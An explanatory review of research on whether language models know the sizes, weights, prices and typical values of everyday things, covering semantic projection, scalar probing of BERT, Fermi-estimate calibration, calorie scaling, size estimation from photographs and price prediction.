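*Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features* (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2022) gives the clearest demonstration that ordering objects doesn't require knowing their magnitudes. It used GloVe, a set of word vectors that is much simpler than a language model. GloVe gives each word a list of 300 numbers, computed from how often words occur near each other in about 42 billion words of web text. Words that appear near similar words have similar lists.

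To build a scale for size, they subtract the vectors for "small", "little" and "tiny" from those for "large", "big" and "huge", in all nine combinations, and average the results. This gives a direction that runs from small to large. The position of a word along it is

score(horse) = (horse · size) / |size|

where the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products, and |size| is the length of the size vector.

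In a made-up example, each word has two numbers, with "large" at (3, 1) and "small" at (1, 1). Subtracting "small" from "large" gives the size direction, (2, 0), which has a length of 2. If "horse" is (2.5, 4), its score is (2.5 × 2 + 4 × 0) / 2 = 2.5. If "mouse" is (0.5, 3.5), its score is 0.5. The horse scores higher, so it ranks as larger, but the scores aren't in metres or any other unit, and they don't show that a horse is five times the size of a mouse.

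Grand and colleagues tried the method on 52 combinations of a category and a property, such as animals by size or clothing by cost. For each, 25 people rated the items on a sliding scale. In the median combination, the method put 65% of pairs in the same order as people did, where chance is 50%. Two halves of the human raters agreed on 88% of pairs. The method's results ranged from 87% for first names ordered by gender to 45% for professions ordered by whether people do them indoors or outdoors. It worked well for animals ordered by size.

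The same vectors can give different orderings for different properties, so the method detects more than whether two animals are alike in general. The McGovern Institute's *What words can convey* (2022) gives the example of dolphins and tigers, which the method places close together for size but far apart for danger and wetness.

The method still recovers much of the ordering when the most extreme items are removed. The researchers tested this because writers call whales huge and mice tiny but say little about the size of a goat. They took the 32 combinations with statistically reliable results and removed the ten most extreme items from each, and agreement with people fell from 73% to 66%. Using only one end of the scale, such as "large" without "small", cut the median correlation with human ratings from 0.47 to 0.06. VEC's matching method also uses one adjective at a time, which may be part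 of the reason BERT's scores with it were so unstable.

These percentages measure only agreement about order. *Semantic projection* (2018), an earlier version of the work by Grand, Blank and colleagues, points out that they don't reflect how far apart two items are. For example, an alligator has to score higher than a dolphin for danger, but the margin doesn't matter. The human ratings also had no units, so the experiment could not have shown whether the vectors contain actual sizes.

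It also compared animals only with animals and cities only with cities, where adjectives are a good guide. Adjectives can mislead when the things compared are of different kinds, as with the cool oven and the hot bath. People write about huge spiders and tiny houses, so a model that relied entirely on adjectives could judge the spider larger than the house, while a model with even rough magnitudes would not. Pairs like these would better test whether an ordering rests on magnitudes. Asking for the number itself is more direct, because knowing that elephants are "huge" doesn't settle whether one weighs 600 kg or 6,000 kg.

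## Putting a number on size, weight and price

An early study that looked for actual weights, lengths and prices in language models didn't ask the models for them. Zhang, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020), in *Do Language Embeddings Capture Scales?*, worked mainly with BERT, which fills in hidden words and can't hold a conversation. They trained probes on its activations instead, a method they call scalar probing. The Stanford AI Lab's example of the dog comes from this study. For the dog's weight, the method works as follows:

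1. The researchers put the object's name into a fixed sentence, "The dog is heavy". For length the sentence is "The dog is big", and for price it is "The dog is expensive".
2. BERT, which stays fixed throughout, processes the sentence and produces a list of 768 numbers that summarises it.
3. The probe uses these numbers to calculate a score for each of twelve buckets. Each bucket covers one order of magnitude, such as 10 to 100 kg.
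4. The probe converts the twelve scores into probabilities that add up to 1.
5. Training adjusts the probe until its probabilities are as close as possible to the distribution of dog weights that Elazar and colleagues collected from the web. The researchers then test the probe on objects that were not in its training data.

Steps 3 and 4 are the whole of the probe's mathematics. If h is BERT's list of numbers, and wᵢ and bᵢ are the weights and the constant that the probe has learned for bucket i, then

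scoreᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ

P(bucket i) = exp(scoreᵢ) / (exp(score₁) + … + exp(score₁₂))

Every object gets the same adjective, so BERT also processes "The feather is heavy". Other wordings, such as "The X is small", gave very similar results.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a simpler probe that predicts a single number, the logarithm of the object's median value. On the web data, it was often no better than a guess that ignored the object. One difficulty is that some words have several meanings. The lengths given for "runner" in the web data have two peaks, one for strips of cloth and one for races, so a single median describes neither.

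### Scoring a near miss

Suppose the web data put all dogs at 10 to 100 kg. Probe A puts them all at 100 to 1,000 kg, which is one bucket too high. Probe B puts them all at 10,000 to 100,000 kg, which is three buckets too high and roughly the weight of a large whale. Zhang and colleagues used three measures, and only one of them gives the two probes different scores.

Accuracy is the share of objects for which the probe's most probable bucket matches the most common bucket in the data. Both probes score 0 on dogs.

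Mean squared error compares the probabilities bucket by bucket:

MSE = [(p₁ − t₁)² + … + (p₁₂ − t₁₂)²] / 12

where pᵢ is the probability the probe gives to bucket i, and tᵢ is the share of real measurements in it. Each probe is off by 1 in the correct bucket and by 1 in the bucket it chose, so both have an error of 2/12, or 0.17.

Earth mover's distance treats the probabilities as piles of earth and measures the work needed to turn one arrangement into the other. For a row of buckets it is

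EMD = |P₁ − T₁| + … + |P₁₂ − T₁₂|

where Pᵢ and Tᵢ are the total probabilities up to and including bucket i. Probe A has to move all its earth by one bucket, so its distance is 1. Probe B has to move it by three, so its distance is 3.

| Prediction for dogs | Accuracy | Squared error | Earth mover's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct bucket | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One bucket too high | 0 | 0.17 | 1 |
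| Three buckets too high | 0 | 0.17 | 3 |

Zhang and colleagues consider earth mover's distance the most robust of the three. Their published distances are on a smaller scale than the ones here, so they are useful only for comparing models with each other.

### What the probes found in 2020

The table gives the accuracy of the twelve-bucket probe, in percent. Word2vec is a set of word vectors from 2013, and ELMo is a small language model from 2018 that builds words from their characters. For every object, the baseline predicts the average of the training objects' distributions.

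| Scale | Baseline | Word2vec | ELMo | BERT | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 24 | 30 | 43 | 42 | 57 |
| Mass | 15 | 26 | 36 | 33 | 54 |
| Price | 24 | 26 | 37 | 33 | 48 |

BERT covers about 55% of the distance from the baseline to the ceiling for length, 47% for mass and 38% for price. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models had learned a significant amount about magnitudes but were far from a common-sense understanding of scale.

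The ceiling is low because it is the score from picking one real measurement of the object at random and naming its bucket. A probe that always named each object's most common bucket would score 100%, so BERT was further from a perfect score than the table suggests. But the web data are unreliable, so a probe could lose points for a correct answer, such as the weight of an alfalfa plant.

Some of BERT's success probably came from recognising an object's category, the weakness of probes described earlier. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test for mass with animals only. BERT's accuracy rose from 33% to 41%, which they attribute to the narrower context, because a "crane" can then only be a bird. But the baseline rose from 15% to 30%, so BERT's lead shrank from 18 points to 11, apparently because knowing that something is an animal no longer helped. Since BERT still led, its activations do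 seem to separate heavier animals from lighter ones, or at least kinds of animal such as insects and mammals.

ELMo did slightly better than BERT with about an eighth as many parameters. Zhang and colleagues think this is because ELMo handles numbers better by processing them digit by digit. If models learn the magnitudes of things from the numbers written near their names, a model that can't interpret "14,000" will learn little from a sentence about an elephant's weight.

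They tested this idea by training a new version of BERT, NumBERT, on text in which they had rewritten every number in scientific notation. For example, 314.1, which is 3.141 × 10², became the digits 3141, a marker for the exponent, and the exponent 2. The order of magnitude then appears as a separate item that the model can link directly to the noun.

Whether this helped depends on the measure. NumBERT's accuracy was slightly lower than BERT's, at 40% against 42% for length, and 32% against 33% for both mass and price. But it did better on earth mover's distance, where lower is better, with 0.052 against 0.056 for length, 0.057 against 0.062 for mass, and 0.051 against 0.054 for price. Accuracy depends only on whether the most probable bucket is the right one, not on how close a wrong one is. NumBERT probably chose the right bucket a little less often but placed more of its remaining probability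 nearby. All of these differences are small.

Two further tests favoured NumBERT more clearly. The researchers applied probes trained on the web data to Amazon prices, using narrower buckets that each covered a factor of four. The twelve-bucket probe was right 18% of the time with NumBERT and 14% with BERT, against a baseline of 4%. On the VerbPhysics comparisons, the single-number probe scored 76% with NumBERT and 71% with BERT. The Amazon result is stronger evidence than the original test because it used prices that shops had actually charged.

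The BERT model that Zhang and colleagues probed has 110 million parameters, and many models that now run on a laptop have more than 100 times as many. Their results show what one generation of models had learned. Anyone can now ask a language model directly for an object's size, weight or price.

### Fermi questions

A Fermi question, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, asks for a rough estimate of something few people have measured, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. The answer usually combines several magnitudes, here the areas of a penny and of Pennsylvania. A correct answer is good evidence that a model can use what it knows about size, but a wrong one could come from a bad value for either area or from the arithmetic.

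In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) built a test called FermiEval from 500 such questions used in Science Olympiad, an American school competition. They gave it to small, cheap models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Each model had to give a range of powers of ten that it was, for example, 99% certain contained the true value. At that level, 99% of the ranges should have contained the true value, but on average only 65% did.

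Asking the models for more certainty made almost no difference to how often their ranges contained the answer. For GPT-4o-mini, this was 63% of the time when it was asked for 90% certainty, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. Someone who is unsure whether a piano weighs 200 or 400 kg can be more certain of being right by answering "100 to 1,000 kg", but the models rarely widened their ranges in this way.

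Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model answers as if it had access to only part of its own distribution of possible values, and a different part each time. This would explain why the ranges stop widening, but they do not test this assumption directly. There is better evidence that GPT-4o-mini's internal probabilities were less overconfident than its answers. When the researchers built the ranges from the probabilities the model gave to different exponents, the ranges contained the correct answer 85%, 89% and 90% of the time.

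Some of the misses may be due to errors in the answer key. It gives 10¹³ as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania. The state covers about 119,000 km² and a penny about 2.85 cm², so the answer should be roughly 4 × 10¹⁴. A model that calculated this correctly and gave a narrow range would have been marked wrong. Epstein and colleagues print only four questions as examples, including this one, so it is hard to say how common such errors are.

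Leading models are also overconfident, though apparently less so. In *QuantSightBench* (2026), which tests numerical forecasts, models gave ranges that were meant to have a 90% chance of containing the outcome. The ranges contained it 79% of the time for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 76% for xAI's Grok 4 and 75% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Newer models generally did better than their predecessors. These figures can't be compared directly with FermiEval's, because forecasts involve uncertainty about the future and estimates of things like a piano's weight don't.

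*OpenEstimate* (2025) asked six leading models to estimate real-world quantities and to state how uncertain they were. It calculated that their answers were about as informative as five real observations of each quantity. Five observations are useful to someone who knows nothing about a quantity, but they leave a lot of uncertainty about the average and even more about the extremes.

### Errors that models share

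If a model's mistakes were random, averaging many of its answers to the same question would remove most of them. Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025), in *Probing LLM World Models*, found some benefit from combining answers. When they asked models how many marbles or coins would fit into containers such as a measuring cup, the median of 30 answers was consistently closer to the truth than the mean or the most frequent answer.

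Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested the same idea on a much larger scale and found that averaging hardly helped. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 Fermi questions from 15 open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. They measured errors in powers of ten:

error = log₁₀(estimate) − log₁₀(true value)

Errors are measured in powers of ten, so an estimate of 200 kg for a 20 kg dog has an error of 1. Depending on the model, 12% to 34% of single answers were correct to the order of magnitude, meaning an error of at most 0.5 in either direction. Another 30% to 63% were wrong by a factor of more than 100.

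Fortuna and Bertalanič then divided each error into three parts: the model's overall bias, its average error on that question, and the variation from one attempt to the next. Averaging can reduce only the last part. In the typical model, about 91% of the variation in errors came from the question, so a model that got a question wrong once was usually wrong by a similar amount each time it answered that question. Averaging 30 answers reduced the error by 1.7%. Letting copies of a model see and revise each other's answers made them agree much more but barely improved their accuracy.

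Different models also tended to err in the same direction on the same questions. Combining five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with averaging each model's answers separately, but the combination was no better than the best of the five. Fortuna and Bertalanič can't say why the models share errors. The models may have learned the same wrong figures from similar text, or the questions may be misleading. Mistakes in the answer key are a less likely explanation, since the researchers found possible mistakes in only 5.5% of the questions, and removing those questions changed the results little.

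One experiment suggests that the models' errors came more from wrong estimates of quantities than from wrong arithmetic. The researchers had some of the models list the factors in an estimate and had a computer multiply them. The share of answers that were more than 100 times too high or too low rose from 51.5% to 66.9%. Multiplying several wrong factors exactly can produce a worse answer than a single rough guess.

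All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the switch at around two million. The strength of this bias varied between models. A model in the middle of the range would give an answer about 11 times too high when the true value was about two thousand.

Someone who can't tell whether an answer is a thousand or a million does best, on average, to guess somewhere in between, so it was reasonable for the models' estimates to lean toward the middle. They didn't lean too far, because when the researchers fitted the formula that best converted estimates into true values, it moved the extreme estimates even closer to the middle. The underlying problem was that the models didn't know the answers well enough.

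None of the 15 was a leading model, and the researchers switched off step-by-step "thinking" in those that have it. So the figures are a better guide to small models answering quickly than to the best models available.

### The weight of a meal

In some questions, uncertainty can't excuse a pull towards the middle. Twice as much rice contains twice as much energy, whatever the energy content of rice. Riccio, Maturo and Brezeanu (2026), in *Energy estimates of open-weight large language models across stated food weights*, asked seven open models for the calories in 168 foods. They gave the weight of each food exactly, at nine values from a quarter of a usual portion to four times a usual portion. They then measured how the estimates grew with the weight:

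estimate ∝ weight^β

If β is 1, doubling the weight doubles the estimate. If β is 0.7, doubling the weight raises the estimate by only 62%.

Every model had a β below 1. Three came close: Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at 0.98, and Google's Gemma 4 at 0.95. The other four scored between 0.55 and 0.71. These four were nearly right on average for a usual portion, but they overestimated a quarter portion by 47% to 130% and underestimated a quadruple portion by 20% to 34%. For a food with 200 kcal per 100 g and a usual portion of 100 g, errors like those of Llama 3.1 8B, the worst of the seven, would give about 115 kcal for 25 g (the correct answer is 50) and about 530 kcal for 400 g (the correct answer is 800).

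The models had the knowledge to do better. When Riccio and colleagues asked for the calories per 100 g, the typical error was between 9% and 21%, and three of the four models that scaled badly were more accurate than two of those that scaled well. When the prompt stated the calories per 100 g, the same three scaled almost perfectly. Llama 3.1 8B still made frequent mistakes and often repeated the figure for 100 g.

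The simplest fix was to ask the model only for the calories per 100 g and have a program do the multiplication. For the four models that scaled badly, this reduced the typical error at the extreme weights from a factor of 1.47–2.43 to 1.20–1.38.

These models had learned the right magnitude but didn't use it. They seem to have answered partly from memory of what a plate of the food usually contains. A test of only ordinary portions would not have revealed the problem. People who weigh their food because of diabetes need the answer for the portion in front of them.

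### Sizes from photographs

To judge an object's size from a photograph, a model has to combine what it sees with what it knows about such objects, because a small object close to the camera can look exactly like a large one further away. The photograph might still help, since it shows the actual object and often other things to compare it with.

Meivar, Perek and colleagues (2026), in *Ill-Posed by Design*, measured objects in 70 ordinary scenes, including kitchens, desks and living rooms. They wrote 331 questions such as "How tall is this microwave?", with answers from 0.8 to 245 cm. They gave 12 open vision-trained models the questions with photographs of the scenes. For comparison, they gave one person the same questions and photographs, and OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 the questions alone. An answer counted as correct if it was within 10% of the true length.

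| Who answered | Saw the photograph | Within 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Person | yes | 39.3% |
| ChatGPT 5.5 | no | 36.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | yes | 30.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | yes | 30.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | no | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | no | 20.8% |

ChatGPT 5.5 did better without the photographs than any of the open models did with them, and it got only about eight fewer questions right than the person. This is good evidence that a recent model, given only the names of household objects, can estimate their sizes to within 10% about as often as someone looking at them. The person was less likely to be badly wrong, though, with an average error of 6.5 cm against 9.5 cm for ChatGPT 5.5. OpenAI also trains its ChatGPT models on images, so the result doesn't show that a model can learn these sizes from text alone.

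The open models did use some information from the photographs, as the last four rows of the table show. Meivar and colleagues altered the pictures to find out what it was. When they greyed out everything except an object other than the one in the question, accuracy fell clearly in 8 of the 12 models, by about 20 points for Qwen3-VL-235B. The models were therefore using the picture to identify the object. Warping the whole scene, which disturbs its perspective, reliably reduced accuracy in only one model. Meivar and colleagues conclude that a model's answer in centimetres is mostly the usual size for the category, with some adjustment for what the picture shows.

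Another test by Meivar and colleagues is weaker evidence than it seems. They cut out the object, placed it on a plain grey background and enlarged it by 40%. In the median case, the answers of all 12 models stayed the same. They interpret this as a failure to use apparent size, but with the scene removed, nothing in the picture indicates how far away the object is, so a careful person wouldn't change their answer either.

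Removing the scene is more informative, because a model could judge an object's size by comparing it with a nearby mug or door. Qwen3-VL-235B did slightly better with the object alone (33.0%) than with the full scene (30.7%), so it seems to have gained nothing from the surroundings. Qwen3.5-397B fell from 30.4% to 23.7% when the surroundings were removed, so it may have been using them to judge scale, or just to recognise the object.

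Training three smaller models on about 10,000 measurements of nine kinds of object improved their accuracy by 2 to 12 points. Meivar and colleagues then repeated the alterations and found that the models had got better at using the clues they already relied on, but still did not use perspective.

### Prices

Unlike its height, a microwave's price depends on its condition and on when and where someone sells it. Even a model that has learned prices perfectly from its training text may therefore give a wrong answer.

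Second-hand goods are the extreme case. In *LLP*, Wang, You and colleagues (2025) describe a system that suggests prices to sellers on Xianyu, China's largest marketplace for second-hand goods. They tested it on 72,561 listings and counted a suggestion as correct if it was within 20% of the seller's asking price. The system is based on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They tested the model with and without tuning (further training on several hundred thousand Xianyu listings) and with and without retrieval, which adds the descriptions and prices of 50 similar recent listings to the prompt.

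| Model | Tuned on Xianyu listings | Sees 50 similar listings | Within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | no | no | 17.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | yes | no | 21.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | no | yes | 49.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | yes | yes | 53.4% |
| LLP (full system) | yes | yes | 54.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | no | yes | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | no | yes | 53.4% |

Tuning alone added four points, while showing the model similar listings added almost 32. On 611 kinds of product missing from the tuning data, the tuned model without listings was right about 6% of the time, and the untuned model with listings was right 34.6% of the time. Tuning seems to have taught the model what particular goods cost when the data were collected, which helped little with anything else.

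Averaging the prices of 50 similar listings, without a language model, was right 23% of the time. The untuned model was right more than twice as often, so its accuracy didn't come from the listings alone. Presumably it could pick out the listings that were most comparable. It could do this without knowing what a used phone costs, as long as it had learned that damage such as a cracked screen lowers the price.

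Wang and colleagues illustrate this with three listings for an iPhone 16 that differed only in battery condition. The full system suggested $840 for a battery at 95% of its original capacity, $780 at 70% and $653 for a dead one. The marketplace's previous system, which grouped products by model and storage, suggested $870 for all three.

The larger models in the table were also given the listings, so their scores don't measure how much they knew about prices on their own. The target is also imprecise, because asking prices depend on how quickly the seller wants to sell. Wang and colleagues attribute about 40% of the system's failures in live use to such differences between sellers. In a ten-day trial on the marketplace, 72% of suggestions were within 20% of the price the seller chose, up from 40% with the previous system. But the sellers saw the suggestion before choosing, which probably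 brought many of their prices closer to it.

An informal test with more recent models had better results. The newsletter post *Best LLM at Predicting Car Auctions* compared models' guesses with final auction prices and found the guesses impressively accurate, even though the models had no special preparation. Google's Gemini did particularly well. GPT-5.5 consistently guessed too high, especially for cheaper cars, and Grok 4.3 consistently guessed too low. GPT-5.5's errors on cheap cars resemble the pull towards the middle in Fermi questions, though Grok's errors don't.

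### Out-of-date prices

Prices continue to change after a model's training text ends. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, warn that a model may mix outdated facts into an answer without any sign that it has done so. Prompts may also omit the date, as do the standard instructions printed in *Quantile Regression with Large Language Models for Price Prediction* (2025), which ask for the price of Amazon products in US dollars.

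A developer's stated training cutoff doesn't reliably show how recent a model's knowledge of prices is. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) asked versions of OpenAI's models how fast prices had been rising in the UK, without giving them any economic data. The answers varied with the model's release date, even among models whose training text supposedly ended in the same month, September 2021. The later models seem to have learned about the high inflation of 2022 from further training.

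Search Engine World's *AI Invented Zero Changes and Missed 242 Real Ones* reports a test of 15 consumer assistants on facts about companies, including prices, products and chief executives. The assistants gave the old answer 242 times when a fact had changed, but never invented a change in 195 attempts when nothing had. They usually gave old answers without warning and sometimes labelled them as current. One attached "in 2026" to a price from 2024. The source is a trade website, and its count combines prices with other facts, so it gives no error rate for prices alone.

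Groceries would make a good test, because people buy them every week and would notice a price that was three years old. The food prices that Bui and colleagues used are the closest to such a test, but their experiment compared kilograms with pounds and local currencies with dollars. To separate outdated knowledge from missing knowledge, researchers would need to ask a model for the price of a litre of milk in one town on several dates, some before the end of the training text and some after it. A model that was accurate for the earlier dates and gave the same figure for the later ones would have learned the price of milk but not its later increase.

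## What is typical and how much values vary

The question "How many hours of television does a person watch in a day?" has more than one right answer. Suppose five people watch 2, 2, 3, 4 and 6 hours. The mean (the total divided by five) is 3.4 hours, the median (the middle value) is 3, and the most common value is 2. A broadcaster estimating total viewing needs the mean, but three of the five people watch less than that.

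The typical value can be different again, because people's expectations seem to depend partly on what they think is good. In *What Comes to Mind?* (2020), the psychologist Adam Bear and colleagues asked people about daily television. On average, participants put the mean at 3.38 hours and the ideal at 1.63, and the first number that came to mind was 2.87. For a night's sleep, they put the mean at 6.69 hours and the ideal at 7.84, and the first number was 7.32. In both cases, the first number lies between the mean and the ideal. This didn't happen in every category. For cups of coffee in a day, the first number was 2.72, higher than both the mean of 2.21 and the ideal of 1.84. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues reprint these results in *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2024, revised 2025), the later version of their study of GPT-4's first-to-mind numbers.

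The gaps between mean, median and most common value grow with the spread. Many everyday quantities, including prices, have a long tail of high values, and statisticians often describe them with a bell curve over the logarithms of the values. The instructions that *OpenEstimate* gave its models include the formulas for this case:

median = exp(μ)

mean = exp(μ + σ²/2)

most common value = exp(μ − σ²)

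Here μ is the centre of the bell curve and σ is its spread. If σ is 0.5, the mean is 13% above the median and the most common value is 22% below the median. If σ is 1, the mean is about 4.5 times the most common value. A model that answers with the most common price can therefore score badly on a test that expects the mean, even if it has learned the distribution of prices accurately.

### Feeding a model its own guesses

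People reveal what they expect when they predict a whole from a part. In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition* (2006), the psychologists Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum told people, for example, how long a film had been running and asked for its total length. A good prediction depends on how common films of each length are. For someone who walks in at a random moment, the rule is

P(length | time so far) ∝ P(length) / length

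for every length greater than the time so far, where ∝ means "is proportional to". The division is there because a random moment is less likely to fall in any particular minute of a long film than of a short one.

Suppose half of all films last 90 minutes, 40% last 120 and 10% last 180. If a film has been running for 100 minutes, it can't be a 90-minute film. The rule gives 0.4/120 for a length of 120 minutes and 0.1/180 for 180. That is a ratio of six to one, so the probability of 120 minutes is 86%. After 30 minutes, all three lengths are possible, and 90 minutes is the most probable at 59%.

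Griffiths and Tenenbaum compared people's predictions with this kind of calculation, using real records. The two agreed well for most quantities, including lifespans and film lengths, so people as a group seem to know both what is typical and how much these quantities vary. But people overestimated the reigns of the Pharaohs, apparently because they applied modern lifespans to ancient Egypt.

Zhu and Griffiths worked in the opposite direction, feeding GPT-4's guesses back to it to find out what it expected. For film lengths, one of their chains might go like this, with invented numbers:

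| Step | Time so far, drawn at random | GPT-4's guess at the full length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 430 min | 480 min |
| 2 | 210 min | 240 min |
| 3 | 95 min | 130 min |
| 4 | 40 min | 110 min |
| 5 | 72 min | 115 min |

GPT-4 guesses a film's total length from the number of minutes it has already run. The first number is random between 0 and 800, and each later one is random between 0 and the previous guess. Starting at 430 minutes forces an extreme guess, but by the fourth step GPT-4's guesses no longer depend on the starting number and depend instead on its expectations about film length.

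The method depends on random answers, though. If GPT-4 held the three-length belief above but always gave the most probable length, it would answer 90 minutes for any film that had been running for less than that. Every later draw would then be below 90, so the chain would stay at 90. Nearly all chains would end there, even though the model believed half of all films were longer. The chains are therefore better evidence of what GPT-4 considers typical than of how much it thinks values vary.

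Zhu and Griffiths ran the chains for six everyday quantities that an earlier study had tested on people in the same way. GPT-4's most common values matched people's for all six, including lifespans, film lengths and cake-baking times. They judged this by eye because the earlier study published its human results only as graphs. The full distributions sometimes differed, most of all for Pharaohs' reigns, where GPT-4's predictions were more realistic than people's.

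Zhu and Griffiths discuss how the answers compare with reality for only one of the six, the Pharaohs. The evidence for lifespans and films is indirect. GPT-4's typical values resemble people's, and Griffiths and Tenenbaum had found that people's expectations were close to real records.

Zhu and Griffiths estimate that the chains settled after two steps for lifespans, three for cakes, five for film lengths, ten for the length of poems and eleven for film takings. Poem lengths and film takings vary enormously, so a very high starting value remains believable for longer. Each chain had only 12 steps, so the result for film takings is the least secure.

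All six are also quantities that people write down, so GPT-4's good results don't show that it would do as well on quantities people rarely record.

### Does "typical" lean towards the ideal?

In the first version of the study by Sivaprasad and colleagues, the numbers GPT-4 gave as first to mind were too small to be good evidence of a pull towards the ideal. The revised version uses 500 categories and a plainer question, such as "What is the number of hours of TV a person watches in a day?" For 444 of the categories, GPT-4 gave usable answers in which the average and the ideal differed. In 304 of these (68%), its answer to the plainer question fell on the ideal side of the average.

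The same happened with nearly all of the other models tested, in 54% to 78% of categories. The revised study includes five pairs of Llama models from Meta, each with a base and an instruction-tuned version. The tuned version leaned further towards the ideal in every pair, but four of the five base models already leaned clearly that way. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from the original training on text.

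Sivaprasad and colleagues interpret this as evidence that a model's answers mix what is common with what is good. But their baseline of 50% for a model with no such tendency is probably too low. When a quantity has a long tail of high values, its median and most common value are both below the mean. A model that answered with the median number of hours of television would therefore be on the ideal side of the average, even with no preference for moderation. This can't explain categories in which more is better, but it could account for some of the 304.

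The experiment with an invented hobby, "glubbing", avoids this problem. The researchers gave GPT-4 a list of 100 people's glubbing hours, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 45. Each number had a grade from A+ to D−. They then asked the model to give the average and, separately, to pick a sample number of hours.

| Which hours had the best grades | Average stated by GPT-4 | Mean of the numbers it picked |
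|---|---|---|
| High | 44.9 | 46.7 |
| Low | 45.0 | 36.5 |
| Close to the mean | 45.0 | 45.0 |

GPT-4 always gave the correct average, so the grades changed only the numbers it picked. The shift towards better-graded numbers was much stronger downwards in this case, but with a mean of 445 it was stronger upwards, so a general preference for small numbers can't be the cause. Telling the model not to favour the better-graded numbers didn't remove the effect. In a similar earlier experiment by Bear and colleagues with 1,200 people, the numbers that came to mind also shifted towards the better grades.

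The prompt included the grades, though, which may have served as a hint to GPT-4 about which number to choose. The experiment is good evidence that a stated ideal affects the model's choices, but weaker evidence that an unstated ideal affects its answers to questions about television.

The researchers also asked GPT-4 to act as a doctor and give recovery times, in weeks, for 35 sets of symptoms. For 26 of them, its answer fell on the ideal side of the average it had stated. The ideal was usually a shorter recovery, so its answers tended to be optimistic. Recovery times probably have a long tail, because a few patients take months, so some of the optimism may again be the difference between a median and a mean. A patient who planned time off work around the answer could still run short of leave.

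Sivaprasad and colleagues also report that the direction and strength of GPT-4's pull did not correlate with people's (−0.02), and conclude that the model's ideals differ from human ones. But this comparison used GPT-4's answers to the original first-to-mind question, which were implausibly small and are a poor measure of its ideals.

A second comparison used ratings of descriptions instead of numbers of this kind. GPT-4 read short descriptions of, for example, six different grandmothers, and rated how average, how ideal and how good an example of a grandmother each one was. In 39 of 46 cases, its good-example rating was shifted from its average rating toward its ideal rating. The correlation with the shift in people's ratings was 0.33. GPT-4 therefore seems to judge good examples somewhat as people do, partly by how ideal they are.

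This makes it risky to ask a model for a "typical" quantity. A model asked for a typical amount of exercise may give the average, the most common amount or something closer to the recommended amount. Asking for the median or the mean by name avoids much of the ambiguity. GPT-4 gave accurate averages for glubbing, which suggests that it can distinguish the average from the ideal when the question does.

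### Spread and groups

Models' repeated answers about everyday quantities vary too little, as they did for random numbers in Jang and colleagues' experiments. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), models had to generate people's heights with a standard deviation (a common measure of spread) of 10 cm. Every model's heights had a standard deviation of only about 1 to 6 cm. The prompt stated the correct spread, so the results can't be narrow because the models didn't know how much people's heights vary.

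In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) instead used models' probabilities to test the models' knowledge of how characteristics vary across the US population. Their benchmark has 169 tasks from ten large public datasets on subjects such as income, health, drug use, household finances and crime. In 75 tasks, the question includes one characteristic of a person, such as age, and in the other 94 it includes two to five. For example, a user might ask how likely a 45-year-old woman who doesn't smoke and has a body mass index of 29 is to have diabetes.

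They asked each model "Has a person aged 16 ever used marijuana?" and read off the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". They also asked it for the probability directly, with a choice of 0%, 100% and twenty ranges of five percentage points in between.

They then compared the answers with the survey data, giving more weight to larger groups. Leaving out a small allowance for sampling error in the surveys, the score is

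score = 100 × (1 − model's error / error of an uninformed guess)

with negative scores counted as 0. For yes-or-no characteristics in the harder tasks, the uninformed guess is either 50% for everyone or the same certain answer for everyone, whichever is closer to the truth.

To see which answers score well, suppose 5% of younger adults and 15% of older adults have a disease, and the two groups are the same size. The best uninformed guess is that nobody has it, which is wrong by 10 percentage points on average.

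| Answer | Younger (truth: 5%) | Older (truth: 15%) | Average error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has it | 0% | 0% | 10 points | 0 |
| The overall rate for everyone | 10% | 10% | 5 points | 50 |
| Three times as common in older people, but both rates doubled | 10% | 30% | 10 points | 0 |
| Close to both rates | 6% | 18% | 2 points | 80 |

When Plečko and colleagues used the probabilities that models assigned to the answers, the best open models averaged 22 out of 100 on tasks with one characteristic and 17 on tasks with several. When they asked models to state the probability directly, the best averages were 41 and 33. The difference is not surprising. If a model estimates that 30% of 16-year-olds have used marijuana, "no" is the better guess about any one of them, so the model could reasonably answer "no" with near certainty.

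OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did better than the open models on 63 of the harder tasks. But giving the overall rate for every group, as in the second row of the table, would have scored 46 on average, and no model clearly beat that. Plečko and colleagues conclude that language models lack robust knowledge of how such characteristics are distributed in the real world.

A model may know the centre of a distribution but miss the differences between groups, which would reconcile this result with GPT-4's good typical values for lifespans and films. News articles often repeat the national rate of diabetes, but hardly anyone writes down the rate for 45-year-old non-smoking women with a particular body mass index. A model would have to infer that rate from separate facts about age, sex, weight and smoking.

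However, the scores don't establish that this happened. A model that always gave the correct overall rate, whatever the group, would have scored about 46, so the lower-scoring models must have had some overall rates wrong or made their answers worse by adjusting for the group. A model can also be exactly right about how much more common a disease is in older people and still score 0 because its overall rate is too high, as the third row of the table shows.

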